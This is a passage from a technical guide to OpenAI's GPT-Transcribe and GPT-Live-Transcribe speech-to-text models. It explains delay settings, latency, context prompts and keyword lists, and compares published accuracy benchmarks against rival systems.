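Where the design allows it, a button that people hold down while they speak is more reliable than any of these methods. The program commits the audio when they let go.

### The five delay settings

The delay setting controls how long the model waits before it shows text. If someone says "the nurse wrote down her weight in kilograms", a longer delay lets the model hear the unit before it has to choose between "weight" and "wait". OpenAI suggests these starting points:

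| Setting | Suggested use |
|---|---|
| `minimal` | Interactions where speed matters most |
| `low` | Live captions |
| `medium` | A balance of speed and accuracy |
| `high` | Work where accuracy matters more than immediate text |
| `xhigh` | Work that can tolerate the longest wait |

OpenAI doesn't give the delays in milliseconds, because they can vary with the model's configuration. It also warns developers not to choose a level based on synthetic speech alone.

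OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about whether GPT-Live-Transcribe supports the `delay` setting. The guide uses `delay` with this model, but according to the reference page, only GPT-Realtime-Whisper, the previous live model, supports it. The reference page is probably out of date, since a developer who tried the setting on the new model found that it affected when text appeared.

### How long the text takes

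The developer tested the delay levels on release day and reported the results in *Realtime API Transcription Feedback*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The test used short utterances and no written context. Partial text appeared much earlier than with the previous transcription model, though the advantage shrank at the highest delay levels. The final transcript took about as long as before, and on average the delay level didn't affect that time.

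The developer gave times only for the older setup, using utterances of one to 16 words. The first text arrived 240 milliseconds after the commit, and the final transcript arrived 527 milliseconds after it. If the new model's final text is "at par", as the developer reported, it also takes roughly half a second. The developer's computer was only about four milliseconds from OpenAI's servers, so most users can expect slightly longer waits.

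These results may be consistent with OpenAI's description of the setting as a trade between speed and accuracy, even though they seem to conflict with it. A commit signals that no more speech is coming, so the model can stop waiting at any delay level. A higher delay would then hold back the partial text but add little time at the end of a turn. This explanation is a guess based on one user's short utterances. The developer didn't report how the setting affects longer speech, or whether the higher levels made the transcript more accurate.

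*VoiceCodeBench* (2026), from Vals AI, which tests AI models, appears to contain the largest published timing of GPT-Live-Transcribe. The test used 300 recordings of English workplace speech, totaling 5.6 hours. GPT-Live-Transcribe took an average of 2.52 seconds from the start of the audio to the first partial text. Vals AI calls this fast, although it was ninth fastest of the eleven systems timed. Mistral's Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime took 0.66 seconds, Deepgram's Nova-3 took 2.17 and Google's Chirp 3 took 7.55.

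Vals AI doesn't state which delay level it used, so the ranking is hard to interpret. If it used a high level, a lower one might have moved the model up the list. It also measured delay from the start of the audio rather than from the first word, so any silence at the beginning of a recording counts as delay. Nobody appears to have published a larger test that compares all five levels.

Time to first text also doesn't reliably predict how soon a finished transcript arrives. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime took 2.69 seconds to produce its first text in the Vals AI test, longer than GPT-Live-Transcribe. But Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming* (2026) reports that the same ElevenLabs model returned its final text 0.14 seconds after a detector found the end of speech. Cartesia's Ink-2 took 0.09 or 0.21 seconds, depending on how it detected the end of a turn. That benchmark came out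 in June, before GPT-Live-Transcribe. If OpenAI's new model needs half a second, it is several times slower than these rivals at returning final text, which is the delay that matters to a voice assistant, though the forum developer used different audio and a different connection.

Averages and medians also hide the slow cases, which people remember. Daily recommends looking at the 95th percentile, the time within which 95 of 100 transcripts arrive. If a service never confirms that a transcript is complete, a program has to wait about that long on every turn to be safe. GPT-Live-Transcribe sends a `completed` event after each commit, so the program can continue as soon as the event arrives and has a long wait only when the transcript is slow.

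### Which delay to choose

For captions, `low` is a sensible start. At 150 words a minute, a one-second delay puts the text two or three words behind the speaker, and a three-second delay puts it seven or eight behind, which is enough for a viewer to miss the moment to answer a question. *Measuring STT Latency*, from the rival speech company Deepgram, treats this continuing lag behind the audio as the main measure for captions. Neither the forum developer nor Vals AI reported it for GPT-Live-Transcribe, so it is worth timing some words in the middle of a long session as well as the first. If viewers complain more about wrong words than late ones, `medium` is worth trying next.

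For meeting notes, `high` or `xhigh` makes more sense, because a few seconds' delay hardly matters to a note-taker. If nobody reads the text during the meeting, GPT-Transcribe can transcribe the recording afterwards for about a quarter of the price.

The best setting for voice commands is less clear. OpenAI's advice suggests `minimal`, which suits a program that acts on partial text, such as one that must react to "stop" before the sentence is over. However, partial text can be less accurate. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-Realtime-Whisper's word error rate fell from 7.5% in the first partial text after the end of speech to 5.1% in the final version. Most systems it tested improved much less. Nobody has published the same comparison for GPT-Live-Transcribe.

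Most commands can wait for the final transcript, and the forum test suggests that a higher delay adds little or no time to that wait. It would be reasonable to start with `high`, compare it with `minimal` on real commands, and switch to `minimal` only if the final text arrives sooner without more mistakes. The quiet limit probably matters more than the delay level. With 800 milliseconds of quiet and half a second for the final transcript, a command takes about 1.3 seconds to register. Cutting the limit to 500 milliseconds saves 0.3 seconds at any delay level, but it interrupts more people who pause.

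## Using context to settle ambiguous words

Written context works by changing which words the recogniser considers likely. Take an invented example. A patient on the phone says a single syllable, either "weight" or "wait", and with only the recording to go on, the recogniser favours "wait" by 4 to 1. (The two words sound identical, so this preference comes from how often callers say each one by itself.) The developer then adds the description "A nurse is collecting measurements for a medical chart", which favours "weight" by 9 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives the new odds:

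odds of "weight" to "wait" = 1/4 × 9/1 = 9/4

P("weight") = 9 / (9 + 4) ≈ 69%

The recogniser now writes "weight". The description has corrected an error if the patient was reporting a weight, but introduced one if the patient was asking the nurse to wait. The recogniser writes the same word either way because the recording and the calculation are the same.

Suppose 69% is right for calls of this kind, so that out of 100 such syllables 69 are "weight" and 31 are "wait". Without the description, the recogniser always writes "wait" and gets 31 right. With it, the recogniser always writes "weight" and gets 69 right. This is more accurate overall, but the 31 that were correct before are now wrong. If someone attaches the same description to calls where people say "wait" four times out of five, the number of correct answers per 100 drops from 80 to 20.

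A misleading description does less harm when the audio is clear. If the caller says "late" and the sound favours that word over "weight" by 1,000 to 1, a description that favours "weight" by 9 to 1 only reduces the odds to about 111 to 1, and the model still writes "late". On a bad line, the sound might favour "late" by only 3 to 1, and the same description would make the model write "weight". So over-biasing, which means writing a hinted word that nobody said, is probably most common with noisy audio and very short phrases, which are unfortunately also the cases where people most want context to help.

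OpenAI hasn't published how its models combine context with sound. The models presumably learned to do this from examples and don't multiply explicit odds like these, but any system that lets context overrule weak evidence from the sound has the same tradeoff.

### The four kinds of context

The `prompt` field is for a plain description of the recording, such as its topic or setting. OpenAI tells developers not to restate the task there, so a line like "Transcribe this call accurately" is unnecessary. OpenAI says a prompt can also influence style, for example by keeping punctuation, capital letters and filler words, or by choosing a writing system for a language that has more than one.

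The `keywords` field is a list of exact terms someone may say, such as product names, medications, acronyms or account codes. Each entry can be a word or a phrase, so "Kathryn Oduya" is one keyword. The terms are hints, and the transcript should include a term only if the audio contains it.

OpenAI's examples differ on whether to repeat a keyword in the prompt. The file guide puts the account code "AC-42" in both the prompt and the keywords, whereas the migration guide puts the code only in the keywords and uses the prompt to describe the call as being about billing. The second approach looks safer. A prompt that mentions account AC-42 implies that the call is about that account, so if the caller reads out "AC-43", both fields bias the model towards the wrong code. The file guide's keyword list also includes "billing", a common word that the model almost certainly recognises without help.

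The `languages` field lists the languages to expect, which can also settle ambiguous words. English "see" and Spanish "sí" sound nearly the same, so adding Spanish to the list should make "sí" more likely. That helps on a bilingual call but may cause errors on an English-only call, which is a reason not to add languages just in case.

The rule against line breaks and angle brackets in keywords applies to live sessions too, where OpenAI rejects the `session.update` that contains them. A program that ignores the resulting error may go on transcribing without the new context, and nothing in the transcript would reveal this. Terms copied from a spreadsheet or a web page are a likely source of stray characters, so it makes sense to clean the list first:

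```python
def clean_keywords(terms):
    cleaned = []
    for term in terms:
        term = " ".join(term.split())   # removes line breaks
        if not term or "<" in term or ">" in term:
            print("Skipped:", repr(term))
        elif term not in cleaned:
            cleaned.append(term)
    return cleaned
```

A prompt that is too long causes the same rejection, but OpenAI doesn't give the limit for either new model. The limit for the old `whisper-1` is 224 tokens. A program that keeps adding text to the prompt should therefore drop the oldest text.

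The fourth kind of context is the text of earlier turns, which has no field of its own. GPT-Transcribe uses this text automatically in live sessions. OpenAI's page for GPT-Live-Transcribe lists descriptions, keywords and language hints but does not mention earlier turns.

In its launch post, OpenAI refers to "providing" earlier turns for live audio, which may mean the developer's program has to supply them. With GPT-Live-Transcribe, a program can copy the last few sentences into the prompt and send a new `session.update` before the next turn. OpenAI charges for this model by the minute of audio, so the extra text shouldn't add to the bill.

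If a name is misspelt in an earlier turn, the model may repeat the misspelling in later ones. The same can happen when text is copied from one piece of a split recording to the next. Whisper also uses the transcript of one stretch of audio as context for the next, but it stops doing so when its output looks unreliable, to keep errors from spreading. On a phone line, opening a new session for each call should keep the previous caller's name out of the transcript.

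### Prompting and boosting

There are two common ways to make a recogniser favour a list of words. With keyword prompting, the recogniser receives the list as text along with the audio, and its training determines how much attention it pays to it. With keyword boosting, the software raises the scores of listed words while the recogniser is choosing between possible transcripts. Piskala (2025), in *ProfASR-Bench*, a test of context in professional speech, gives a formula for a closely related method, which adds a separate language model:

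score(text) = P(text | audio) × P(text | context)^λ

λ (lambda) sets the strength of the context. In the nurse example, λ = 1 gives the original result of 69% for "weight". At λ = 0.5, the 9-to-1 ratio shrinks to 3 to 1 and "weight" falls to 43%, so the recogniser writes "wait". At λ = 2, the ratio becomes 81 to 1 and "weight" rises to 95%. A higher λ helps the recogniser recognise more listed words that it would have missed, but also makes it insert more that nobody said.

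Google lets developers adjust the strength of its phrase lists and warns them about false positives. OpenAI documents no such control for `keywords`, and it hasn't said whether the field uses prompting, boosting or both. Developers who find the hints too strong or too weak can therefore change only what they put in the list and the prompt.

### OpenAI's context benchmark

OpenAI tested both models on its own benchmark, Context Aware ASR (automatic speech recognition), with and without a free-form description. It published the live model's scores in the launch post and the file model's scores on X, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026). The scores are for "semantic accuracy", which suggests they measure meaning rather than exact wording.

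| Model | Without description | With description | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 38.5% | 44.6% | 6.1 points |
| GPT-Transcribe | 41.6% | 45.2% | 3.6 points |

If the score is the share of items the model got right, a description eliminated about one in ten of the live model's failures and one in sixteen of the file model's. Both models still failed on about 55% of items. OpenAI presumably chose hard items that depend on context, so the failure rate on ordinary speech should be much lower.

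The live model with a description scored three points higher than the file model without one. The gap between the two models also narrowed from 3.1 points to 0.6 when both had a description. On this sort of material, a sentence of context seems to matter about as much as the choice of model, and adding one takes less work than redesigning a live product to wait for committed turns.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have released the recordings, the descriptions, the number of items or the scoring rule, which makes the results hard to interpret further. A gain of 3.6 points could easily be luck if there were 200 items, since it would amount to about seven of them, but it would be unlikely to be luck with 20,000. The scores also show only the net change. A gain of six items in 100 could mean that the description fixed six and broke none, or that it fixed 20 and broke 14, which would matter to someone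 who transcribes medical calls. OpenAI also reported no scores for keywords on this benchmark.

### Keyword precision and recall

Independent researchers usually measure missed keywords and invented keywords separately. Recall is the share of spoken keywords that the transcript gets right, and precision is the share of keywords in the transcript that are correct:

recall = correct keywords / keywords spoken

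precision = correct keywords / keywords written

Suppose speakers say ten keywords, and the transcript has nine of them right plus three that nobody said. Recall is 9/10, or 90%, and precision is 9/12, or 75%. Researchers often combine the two in an F-score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 82% here. A recogniser that inserted keywords too often could have high recall but very low precision, so readers can't detect over-biasing if a vendor advertises only recall.

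Durmus and colleagues used these measures in Contextual Earnings-22, a dataset of 760 fifteen-second clips from company earnings calls. The researchers used GPT-5 to pick out the names of people, companies and products from the call transcripts, then checked the clips by hand. They ran six systems without a list, with a short list of only the names spoken in the clip, and with a long list of the names from the whole call, about an hour long. Four of the systems, including OpenAI's `whisper-1`, use keyword prompting, and the other two use boosting.

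Both kinds of list raised every system's F-score. Most systems did better with the short list, because the long one contains distractors, which are names that could plausibly come up but don't, and the systems sometimes wrote them anyway. That mainly lowered precision. The long lists also made the task easier than real lists would, because they came from the transcripts and so included nearly every name that mattered, while a list written before a meeting will miss some.

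Word error rate was less consistent, improving a little for some systems, hardly changing for others, and getting worse for `whisper-1`. Two of its failures show how context can damage words that aren't on the list. In one clip, the call operator introduces Nico Margaronis of BRI Danareksa. Without a list, `whisper-1` transcribed the whole sentence but misspelt two of the names. With the correct names supplied, it stopped after "Thanks a lot appreciate that" and left out the introduction. In another clip, the list contained "Citi", "Samarth" and "Agarwal", and `whisper-1` switched to Swedish. It spelt all three names correctly, so the transcript would score full marks on keywords even though an English reader couldn't use the rest.

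Boosting also produced a wrong name in a clip where the speaker greets "Dan" and then "Johan". Without the list, Argmax's system transcribed the names as "Don" and "Yoran". With the list, it corrected "Don" to "Dan" but changed "Yoran" to "Julien", the name of another participant on the list. This may be a more dangerous error than "Yoran", because a real participant's name looks less like a mistake.

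It is unclear whether prompting or boosting is better. Argmax's *Customize Speech-to-Text* (2025) reports that boosting raised the F-score of Argmax's own product from 64% to 92% on an earlier version of the clips. Deepgram, which uses prompting, did about as well. In the later paper, the researchers also concluded that the best prompting and boosting systems are comparable.

None of those tests included the new OpenAI models. Superwhisper, which sells a dictation app, has since tested GPT-Transcribe with keyword lists on two sets of clips (*OpenAI GPT Transcribe*, 2026). Recall was 90.4% and the F-score 93.2% on earnings calls, compared with 91.4% and 94.1% on sentences built around names that sound like common words. The model therefore missed roughly one listed term in eleven. If Superwhisper calculated the F-scores from total counts, precision was about 96% and 97%, so around one in 30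 of the listed terms the model wrote was wrong.

In Superwhisper's *Speech to text benchmarks* (2026), GPT-Transcribe has the highest average F-score of six cloud systems on the two sets, at 93.6%. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 follows at 91.4%, and Superwhisper's own model scores 87.3%. Superwhisper has no obvious reason to favor a competitor, which makes the result more believable.

Superwhisper's test doesn't show how much the lists helped, because the company published no run of GPT-Transcribe on the same clips without them. Its two sets of earnings calls contain different clips, so the higher word error rate on the set with vocabulary (14.8%, compared with 8.4% on the other) doesn't mean that keywords do harm. A label on one of Superwhisper's other runs identifies the vocabulary set as Contextual Earnings-22, whose clips all contain hard names.

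### How long lists go wrong

The most detailed evidence on list length comes from Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*. They compared two versions of Whisper that they had trained to use word lists with three speech LLMs, which are language models that take in both audio and text. They gave each system the rare words in an utterance, then added up to 250 distractors. The table shows the error rate on the rare words alone, for recordings of earnings calls:

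| System | No list | Only the right words | Right words plus 250 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, method A | 18.7% | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Whisper, method B | 18.7% | 9.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 21.6% | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 30.8% | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 24.6% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

VibeVoice-ASR was the best of the five when the list contained only the right words, but it fell behind both versions of Whisper when the list also had 250 distractors. The difference was larger on YouTube recordings, where the model's error rate on rare words fell from 60.2% to 4.2% with the exact list, then rose to 27.9% with the distractors. The distractors barely affected Method A because at each step it first picks the most relevant entry in the list, or none, and ignores the others. Method B treats every entry as an extra word it could write, and most of its additional errors were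 words that nobody had said.

A long list without the right words can be worse than no list. When Huber and Waibel gave method B 250 distractors and none of the rare words in the recording, its error rate on those words rose from 18.7% to 29.0%. The speech LLMs didn't get significantly worse in the same test. A company that used last year's product list for this year's calls would create much the same situation.

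The speech LLMs were also more accurate on words near the beginning of the prompt, so the researchers sorted every list alphabetically to keep the comparison fair. They then tried a filter that asked Qwen3-Omni whether each word was in the audio and kept only the words it detected. With 250 distractors, this reduced VibeVoice-ASR's error rate from 16.4% to 12.1%. However, the filter discarded about 6% of the words that were in the earnings calls, and it needs hundreds of extra queries for each clip.

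*Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (Novitasari, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with a speech LLM at IBM. Both a 200-word list and a ten-word list contained all the right words, but the error rate on listed words fell from 20.5% to 5.8% with the longer list and to 4.2% with the shorter one.

If OpenAI built its new models from a language model, as their names suggest, they probably behave more like the speech LLMs. Superwhisper's high precision figures suggest that GPT-Transcribe handles lists fairly well, but Superwhisper doesn't report how long the lists were.

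### Why word error rate may not change

Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) report the strongest negative result in *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*. They tested two older models, OpenAI's `gpt-4o-transcribe` and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but neither of the July releases. The audio was 10.6 hours of interviews from Skagway, Alaska, on 19 sides of worn cassettes from the 1970s and 1980s. They transcribed each side without a prompt, with generic instructions, and with the full context that one volunteer used in his everyday work: the speakers' names, a line of biography and a standard list of 34 local places, people and railway terms.

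They registered their hypotheses and froze their scoring code before scoring the full set, which makes it hard to pick a flattering measure afterwards. For `gpt-4o-transcribe`, the median change in word error rate with full context was an increase of 0.6 points (95% interval −1.1 to +1.0), and they found no detectable effect. The result surprised them, so they checked and confirmed that the context had reached the models. "Hostler", a rare railway term on the list, appeared in one interview's transcripts only when the prompt included it.

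The context did help with the words it listed. Across all the tapes, `gpt-4o-transcribe` got "White Pass" right 193 times out of 211 with context, compared with 173 without it, and "Dyea" five times out of 11 instead of never. The error rate on listed words fell from 23.7% to 22.0%. But those words made up only 4.6% of everything said. Ignoring added words, the change in word error rate is approximately:

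change in WER ≈ s × L + (1 − s) × U

Here s is the share of spoken words that are on the list, L is the change in the error rate on those words and U is the change on all the others. For the cassettes:

0.046 × (−1.7) + 0.954 × (+0.2) ≈ +0.1 points

The improvement on listed words lowers the overall error rate by less than a tenth of a point, and a tiny increase in errors on other words cancels it. IBM's much larger improvement also shrinks greatly in the overall rate, because listed words were only 3.9% of its test. The error rate fell by 14.7 points on listed words and 0.1 points on other words, but the overall rate fell only from 3.0% to 2.3%.

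This accounts for most of the apparent conflict between the studies. With a list, `whisper-1` spelt more names correctly, but it also dropped sentences and changed language, so U was positive and the overall error rate rose. Cochran and colleagues describe an earlier study of air-traffic control in which prompts roughly halved the word error rate of smaller Whisper models. They suggest that s was much larger there because pilots and controllers use many call signs and waypoint names. The hypothesis is sensible, but neither study sorted its errors by cause.

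Some models, however, hardly use the prompt at all, which better explains Piskala's results. In ProfASR-Bench, small versions of Whisper and a Qwen model transcribed synthetic speech about finance, medicine, law and technology. Their average word error rate barely changed even when the prompt contained the correct transcript, and misleading prompts didn't reliably make it worse. Ignoring context keeps a model from over-biasing but also from benefiting. OpenAI's benchmark gains suggest that its new models do use the prompt, at least some of the time.

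The cassette study also contains some evidence of over-biasing. Its registered test found no systematic increase, but a later count for `gpt-4o-transcribe` found 75 more correct uses of listed terms and 30 more surplus ones. A historian who will check the tapes could reasonably accept that, but perhaps a pharmacy could not. The prompt also asked for named speakers, and on two cassette sides of one interview the model began adding speaker names to the text. Nobody checked whether the names matched the speakers, so this is a poor substitute for proper speaker labels.

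Results also varied from run to run. When the researchers transcribed four of the sides five more times, results with full context ranged from 10.2 points better to 25.0 points worse than results with none. Someone who transcribes one recording twice, once with keywords and once without, can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the keywords.

### Writing a good keyword list

The studies of other systems don't transfer perfectly to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe, but they mostly point the same way, and following them costs little.

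- Transcribe a sample without keywords first, and list the terms that the model gets wrong. A word it already recognises has little to gain from a hint and can still turn up in the wrong place.
- Make a separate list for each recording. Argmax suggests taking the names of attendees, their companies and those companies' main products from the calendar invitation, or technical terms from the slides of a video. Ten terms that are likely to come up are better than a company glossary of 200. In a long live session, the program can change the list when the topic changes.
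- Write each term exactly as it should appear in the transcript, including capitals and hyphens. "AC-42" is a useful keyword, while "the customer's account number" belongs in the prompt, if anywhere.
- If two terms sound alike and either could come up, include both. Piskala gives the example of a recogniser that wrote "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, for "hydralazine", a drug for high blood pressure. A list with only one of them would favour that drug even when the doctor said the other. Including both should help the model spell them without favouring either, though nobody seems to have tested this on the new models.
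- Put the most important terms first, since the speech LLMs did better with words near the beginning. OpenAI hasn't said whether order matters in its `keywords` field.
- Remove old entries. Last month's patients and discontinued products are distractors, and they may sound like this month's.
- If the vocabulary is too large for a short list, a text model can correct the transcript afterwards, which OpenAI suggests for long lists of terms. A text model hasn't heard the recording, so it may "correct" a word that was right, and someone should compare its changes with the audio.
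- Search the finished transcript for every keyword and listen to the places where it appears. This catches over-biasing, which proofreading often misses because the wrong word is spelt correctly and fits the subject. To catch the opposite error, listen for names that should be there and aren't, and check that the transcript with keywords isn't suddenly much shorter than the one without.

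## How accurate the models are in published tests

At launch, OpenAI published two general accuracy results for each model, in addition to its context benchmark. One is from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, and the other is from a benchmark OpenAI calls Real-World Audio Recording. The live model's figures are in OpenAI's announcement, and IT之家 reported the file model's figures from OpenAI's post on X.

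| Test | New model | Older model | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, 22 languages | GPT-Transcribe, 19.27% | `whisper-1`, 40.37% | 52% |
| Common Voice, 22 languages | GPT-Live-Transcribe, 19.70% | GPT-Realtime-Whisper, 20.33% | 3% |
| Real-world audio, nine languages | GPT-Transcribe, 8.98% | `whisper-1`, 15.21% | 41% |
| Real-world audio, nine languages | GPT-Live-Transcribe, 9.60% | GPT-Realtime-Whisper, 11.65% | 18% |

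The last column is the drop in the error rate divided by the older model's rate. In the first row, that is (40.37 − 19.27) / 40.37, or 52%.

GPT-Transcribe looks like a much bigger advance than GPT-Live-Transcribe, but the two new models are within 0.7 points of each other on both tests. Nearly all of the difference comes from the older model in the comparison. `whisper-1` runs a speech model from 2022, while GPT-Realtime-Whisper was less than three months old. If OpenAI had compared GPT-Transcribe with GPT-Realtime-Whisper, the reduction on Common Voice would have been 5% instead of 52%. If it had compared GPT-Live-Transcribe with `whisper-1`, the reduction would have been 51% instead of 3%. (This assumes that both models transcribed the same recordings, which seems likely because the test names and the numbers of languages match.)

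OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparison with `gpt-4o-transcribe`, the model that GPT-Transcribe directly replaces. OpenAI says that model already had a lower word error rate than the original Whisper models, so some of the 52% is probably progress it had made by March 2025. The figure is relevant to someone still using `whisper-1`, but a `gpt-4o-transcribe` user can't tell from it what to expect.

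The launch figures also omit the languages tested, the score for each language and the live model's delay setting. OpenAI calls its measure a "transcription error rate", which is presumably word error rate for most languages and may be character error rate for languages written without spaces between words, such as Chinese.

### English recordings and the competition

Artificial Analysis measured a word error rate of 3.31% for GPT-Transcribe at launch. The Decoder reported that this was 0.7 percentage points lower than the rate for `gpt-4o-transcribe`, a comparison OpenAI left out. That is about 17% fewer errors.

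The improvement over Whisper is also modest on this test. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists a 4.1% error rate for OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper, so GPT-Transcribe makes about 20% fewer errors, compared with 52% fewer on Common Voice. The leaderboard's test audio is all English, which Whisper already transcribed well. Most of the gain in OpenAI's own test therefore probably comes from other languages, and a company that transcribes only English calls can expect a smaller improvement.

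The Decoder's launch article ranked GPT-Transcribe behind ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 (2.3%), Google's Gemini 3 Pro (2.9%) and Mistral's Voxtral Small (3%). The same three figures appear in The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*, which covered a February edition of the ranking. The launch article's comparison was somewhat favorable to OpenAI because it omitted a Microsoft model that was in third place at 2.4% by early June, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026).

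Competitors have since released better models. On 24 November 2026 the ranking included these:

| System | Company | Word error rate | Price per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | Alibaba | 1.7% | $2.82 |
| Scribe v3 | ElevenLabs | 1.9% | $3.33 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | Microsoft | 2.0% | $1.67 |
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | Mistral | 2.1% | $4.00 |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | xAI | 2.3% | $1.67 |
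| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Google | 2.6% | $5.00 |
| GPT-Transcribe | OpenAI | 3.3% | $4.50 |
| `gpt-4o-transcribe` | OpenAI | 4.0% | $6.00 |
| Whisper Large v2 | OpenAI | 4.1% | $6.00 |

Of the 68 entries, 23 had a lower error rate than GPT-Transcribe, including models from Microsoft and xAI that cost a little over a third as much. At the measured rates, GPT-Transcribe would make about 50 errors in a ten-minute recording of 1,500 words, compared with about 35 for xAI's model and 30 for Microsoft's. For English transcription, GPT-Transcribe is hard to recommend over these two models on accuracy and price alone.

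Artificial Analysis calculates its score from about eight hours of audio. Recordings of people talking to voice agents count for half of the score, speeches in the European Parliament for a quarter, and company earnings calls for a quarter. Artificial Analysis keeps the voice-agent recordings private, which makes it hard for developers to train models on them.

If a model accepts a prompt, Artificial Analysis tells it to transcribe the audio verbatim, an instruction of the kind OpenAI advises developers to leave out. The instruction probably has little effect, but using it means the test doesn't measure any benefit GPT-Transcribe gets from context. The ranking has no margins of error for word error rate, and the earnings-call part has only six recordings. A gap of 0.1 or 0.2 points between neighbouring models could easily be chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the 1.3-point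 gap between OpenAI's and Microsoft's models.

### Results by type of speech

A single average hides how much accuracy varies with the kind of speech. Superwhisper ran GPT-Transcribe on eight sets of English recordings and got an average word error rate of 7.8%:

| Recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| LibriSpeech Other (audiobooks) | 3.3% |
| Common Voice, Australian English | 3.4% |
| Loquacious (a mixed collection) | 6.0% |
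| Phonetic vocabulary (names that sound like common words) | 8.1% |
| Earnings calls | 8.4% |
| Common Voice, spontaneous English | 8.6% |
| AMI (meetings) | 10.0% |
| Earnings calls full of difficult names | 14.8% |

Superwhisper compares its own dictation models in the same benchmark, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its results still follow a plausible pattern, with GPT-Transcribe making few mistakes when people read aloud and roughly two to three times as many when they spoke freely. The average also depends on Superwhisper's decision to include two sets built around hard vocabulary, and would be 6.6% without them.

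Word error rate can also put systems in the wrong order for people who need exact values, such as email addresses and order numbers. VoiceCodeBench, a test of workplace speech built by the company Besimple AI, contains 1,482 such values. Besimple AI gave 19 systems the audio without any hints:

| System | Word error rate | Values recovered | Recordings with every value right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 5.9% | 91.8% | 68.7% |
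| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 6.9% | 91.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-Transcribe | 6.1% | 89.3% | 61.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 5.8% | 87.6% | 54.3% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 4.3% | 84.5% | 50.3% |

GPT-Live-Transcribe came first on exact values, though its lead over ElevenLabs is well within the margin of error. This is the best published result for either OpenAI model, on a task that many businesses care about. The model still got at least one value wrong in 31% of the recordings. AssemblyAI's file model had the lowest word error rate of all 19 systems but came twelfth on exact values. Web addresses were the hardest type of value, and the median system recovered fewer than half of them.

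GPT-Live-Transcribe also did better than GPT-Transcribe on VoiceCodeBench, although OpenAI recommends GPT-Transcribe for accuracy. GPT-Transcribe led by only 0.4 and 0.6 points in OpenAI's own tests, and that small advantage may disappear on some kinds of speech. The speakers in VoiceCodeBench read prepared text in a deliberate dictation style, with symbols spoken aloud ("double dash dry dash run"), so the ranking could be different for a rambling phone call.

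### Noise and whispering

Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed check of OpenAI's claim about loud background noise. For *Beyond Word Error Rate*, they streamed the same audio to eleven live systems in October and early November, with GPT-Live-Transcribe's delay set to `low`.

| Recordings | GPT-Live-Transcribe | GPT-Realtime-Whisper | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
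| Whispering, close microphone | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Distant microphone, quiet room | 8.0% | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| Distant microphone, television on | 29.0% | 41.2% | 10.3% |
| Distant microphone, other people talking | 85.1% | 93.6% | 38.7% |

The whispered recordings are of 107 speakers reading the same passage in a studio. GPT-Live-Transcribe transcribed them well, while Zoom's system had an error rate of 25.0%. The noisy recordings are 100 audiobook sentences that other researchers played in a room and recorded from a distance.

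OpenAI's claim holds against its own previous model, but GPT-Live-Transcribe still ranked twelfth of 14 configurations, both with the television on and with other people talking. With other people talking, most of its errors were missing words, equal to 78% of the words the speaker said. This is a harsh test, and a headset in a busy office would pick up much less background sound. But anyone planning to put one microphone in the middle of a noisy room has good reason to look at Zoom's system first.

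### Languages and accents

Mansoor and colleagues also tested eleven language and dialect sets of 20 clips each. GPT-Live-Transcribe had an error rate of 4.4% for German, 6.5% for Mandarin, 9.4% for French, 11.8% for Hindi and 19.7% for Urdu. Its error rates for Arabic ranged from 6.6% for the standard language to 51.8% for Emirati, with 27.7% for Saudi dialects. Every system failed on at least half of the Emirati clips, though some correct words may have been counted as errors because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and the reference may spell a word differently.

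GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Realtime-Whisper both averaged 14.0% over the ten sets other than Urdu. With Urdu included, the older GPT-Realtime-Whisper was slightly ahead, at 13.9% to 14.5%. These differences could be chance because there were so few clips, but they fit OpenAI's finding of only a 3% reduction across 22 languages.

GPT-Live-Transcribe did much better than Deepgram and Gemini on recordings that switch between languages. The researchers joined pairs of clips, one in English and one in another language, and counted how often a system lost most of either part. With both languages selected, this happened in 6% of recordings for GPT-Live-Transcribe, 40% for Deepgram and 50% for Gemini. With only English selected, the rates were 7%, 99% and 93%. OpenAI's language hints therefore don't seem to stop the model from transcribing other languages, so leaving one off the list is unlikely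 to make it miss half a conversation. The test doesn't cover switches in the middle of a sentence, which bilingual speakers often make.

A team led by Microsoft Research found that the new live model was worse than the old one on natural conversation. Tu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report*, tested both on conversations in nine languages and on four sets of meetings:

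| Recordings | GPT-Live-Transcribe | GPT-Realtime-Whisper | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| English conversation | 21.9% | 20.7% | 8.4% |
| Portuguese conversation | 53.5% | 38.9% | 20.8% |
| Japanese conversation | 33.5% | 36.5% | 16.5% |
| Average of nine languages | 33.8% | 27.3% | 13.7% |
| English meetings, one distant microphone | 43.4% | 43.9% | 27.2% |
| English meetings, headset microphones | 30.8% | 29.6% | 19.9% |

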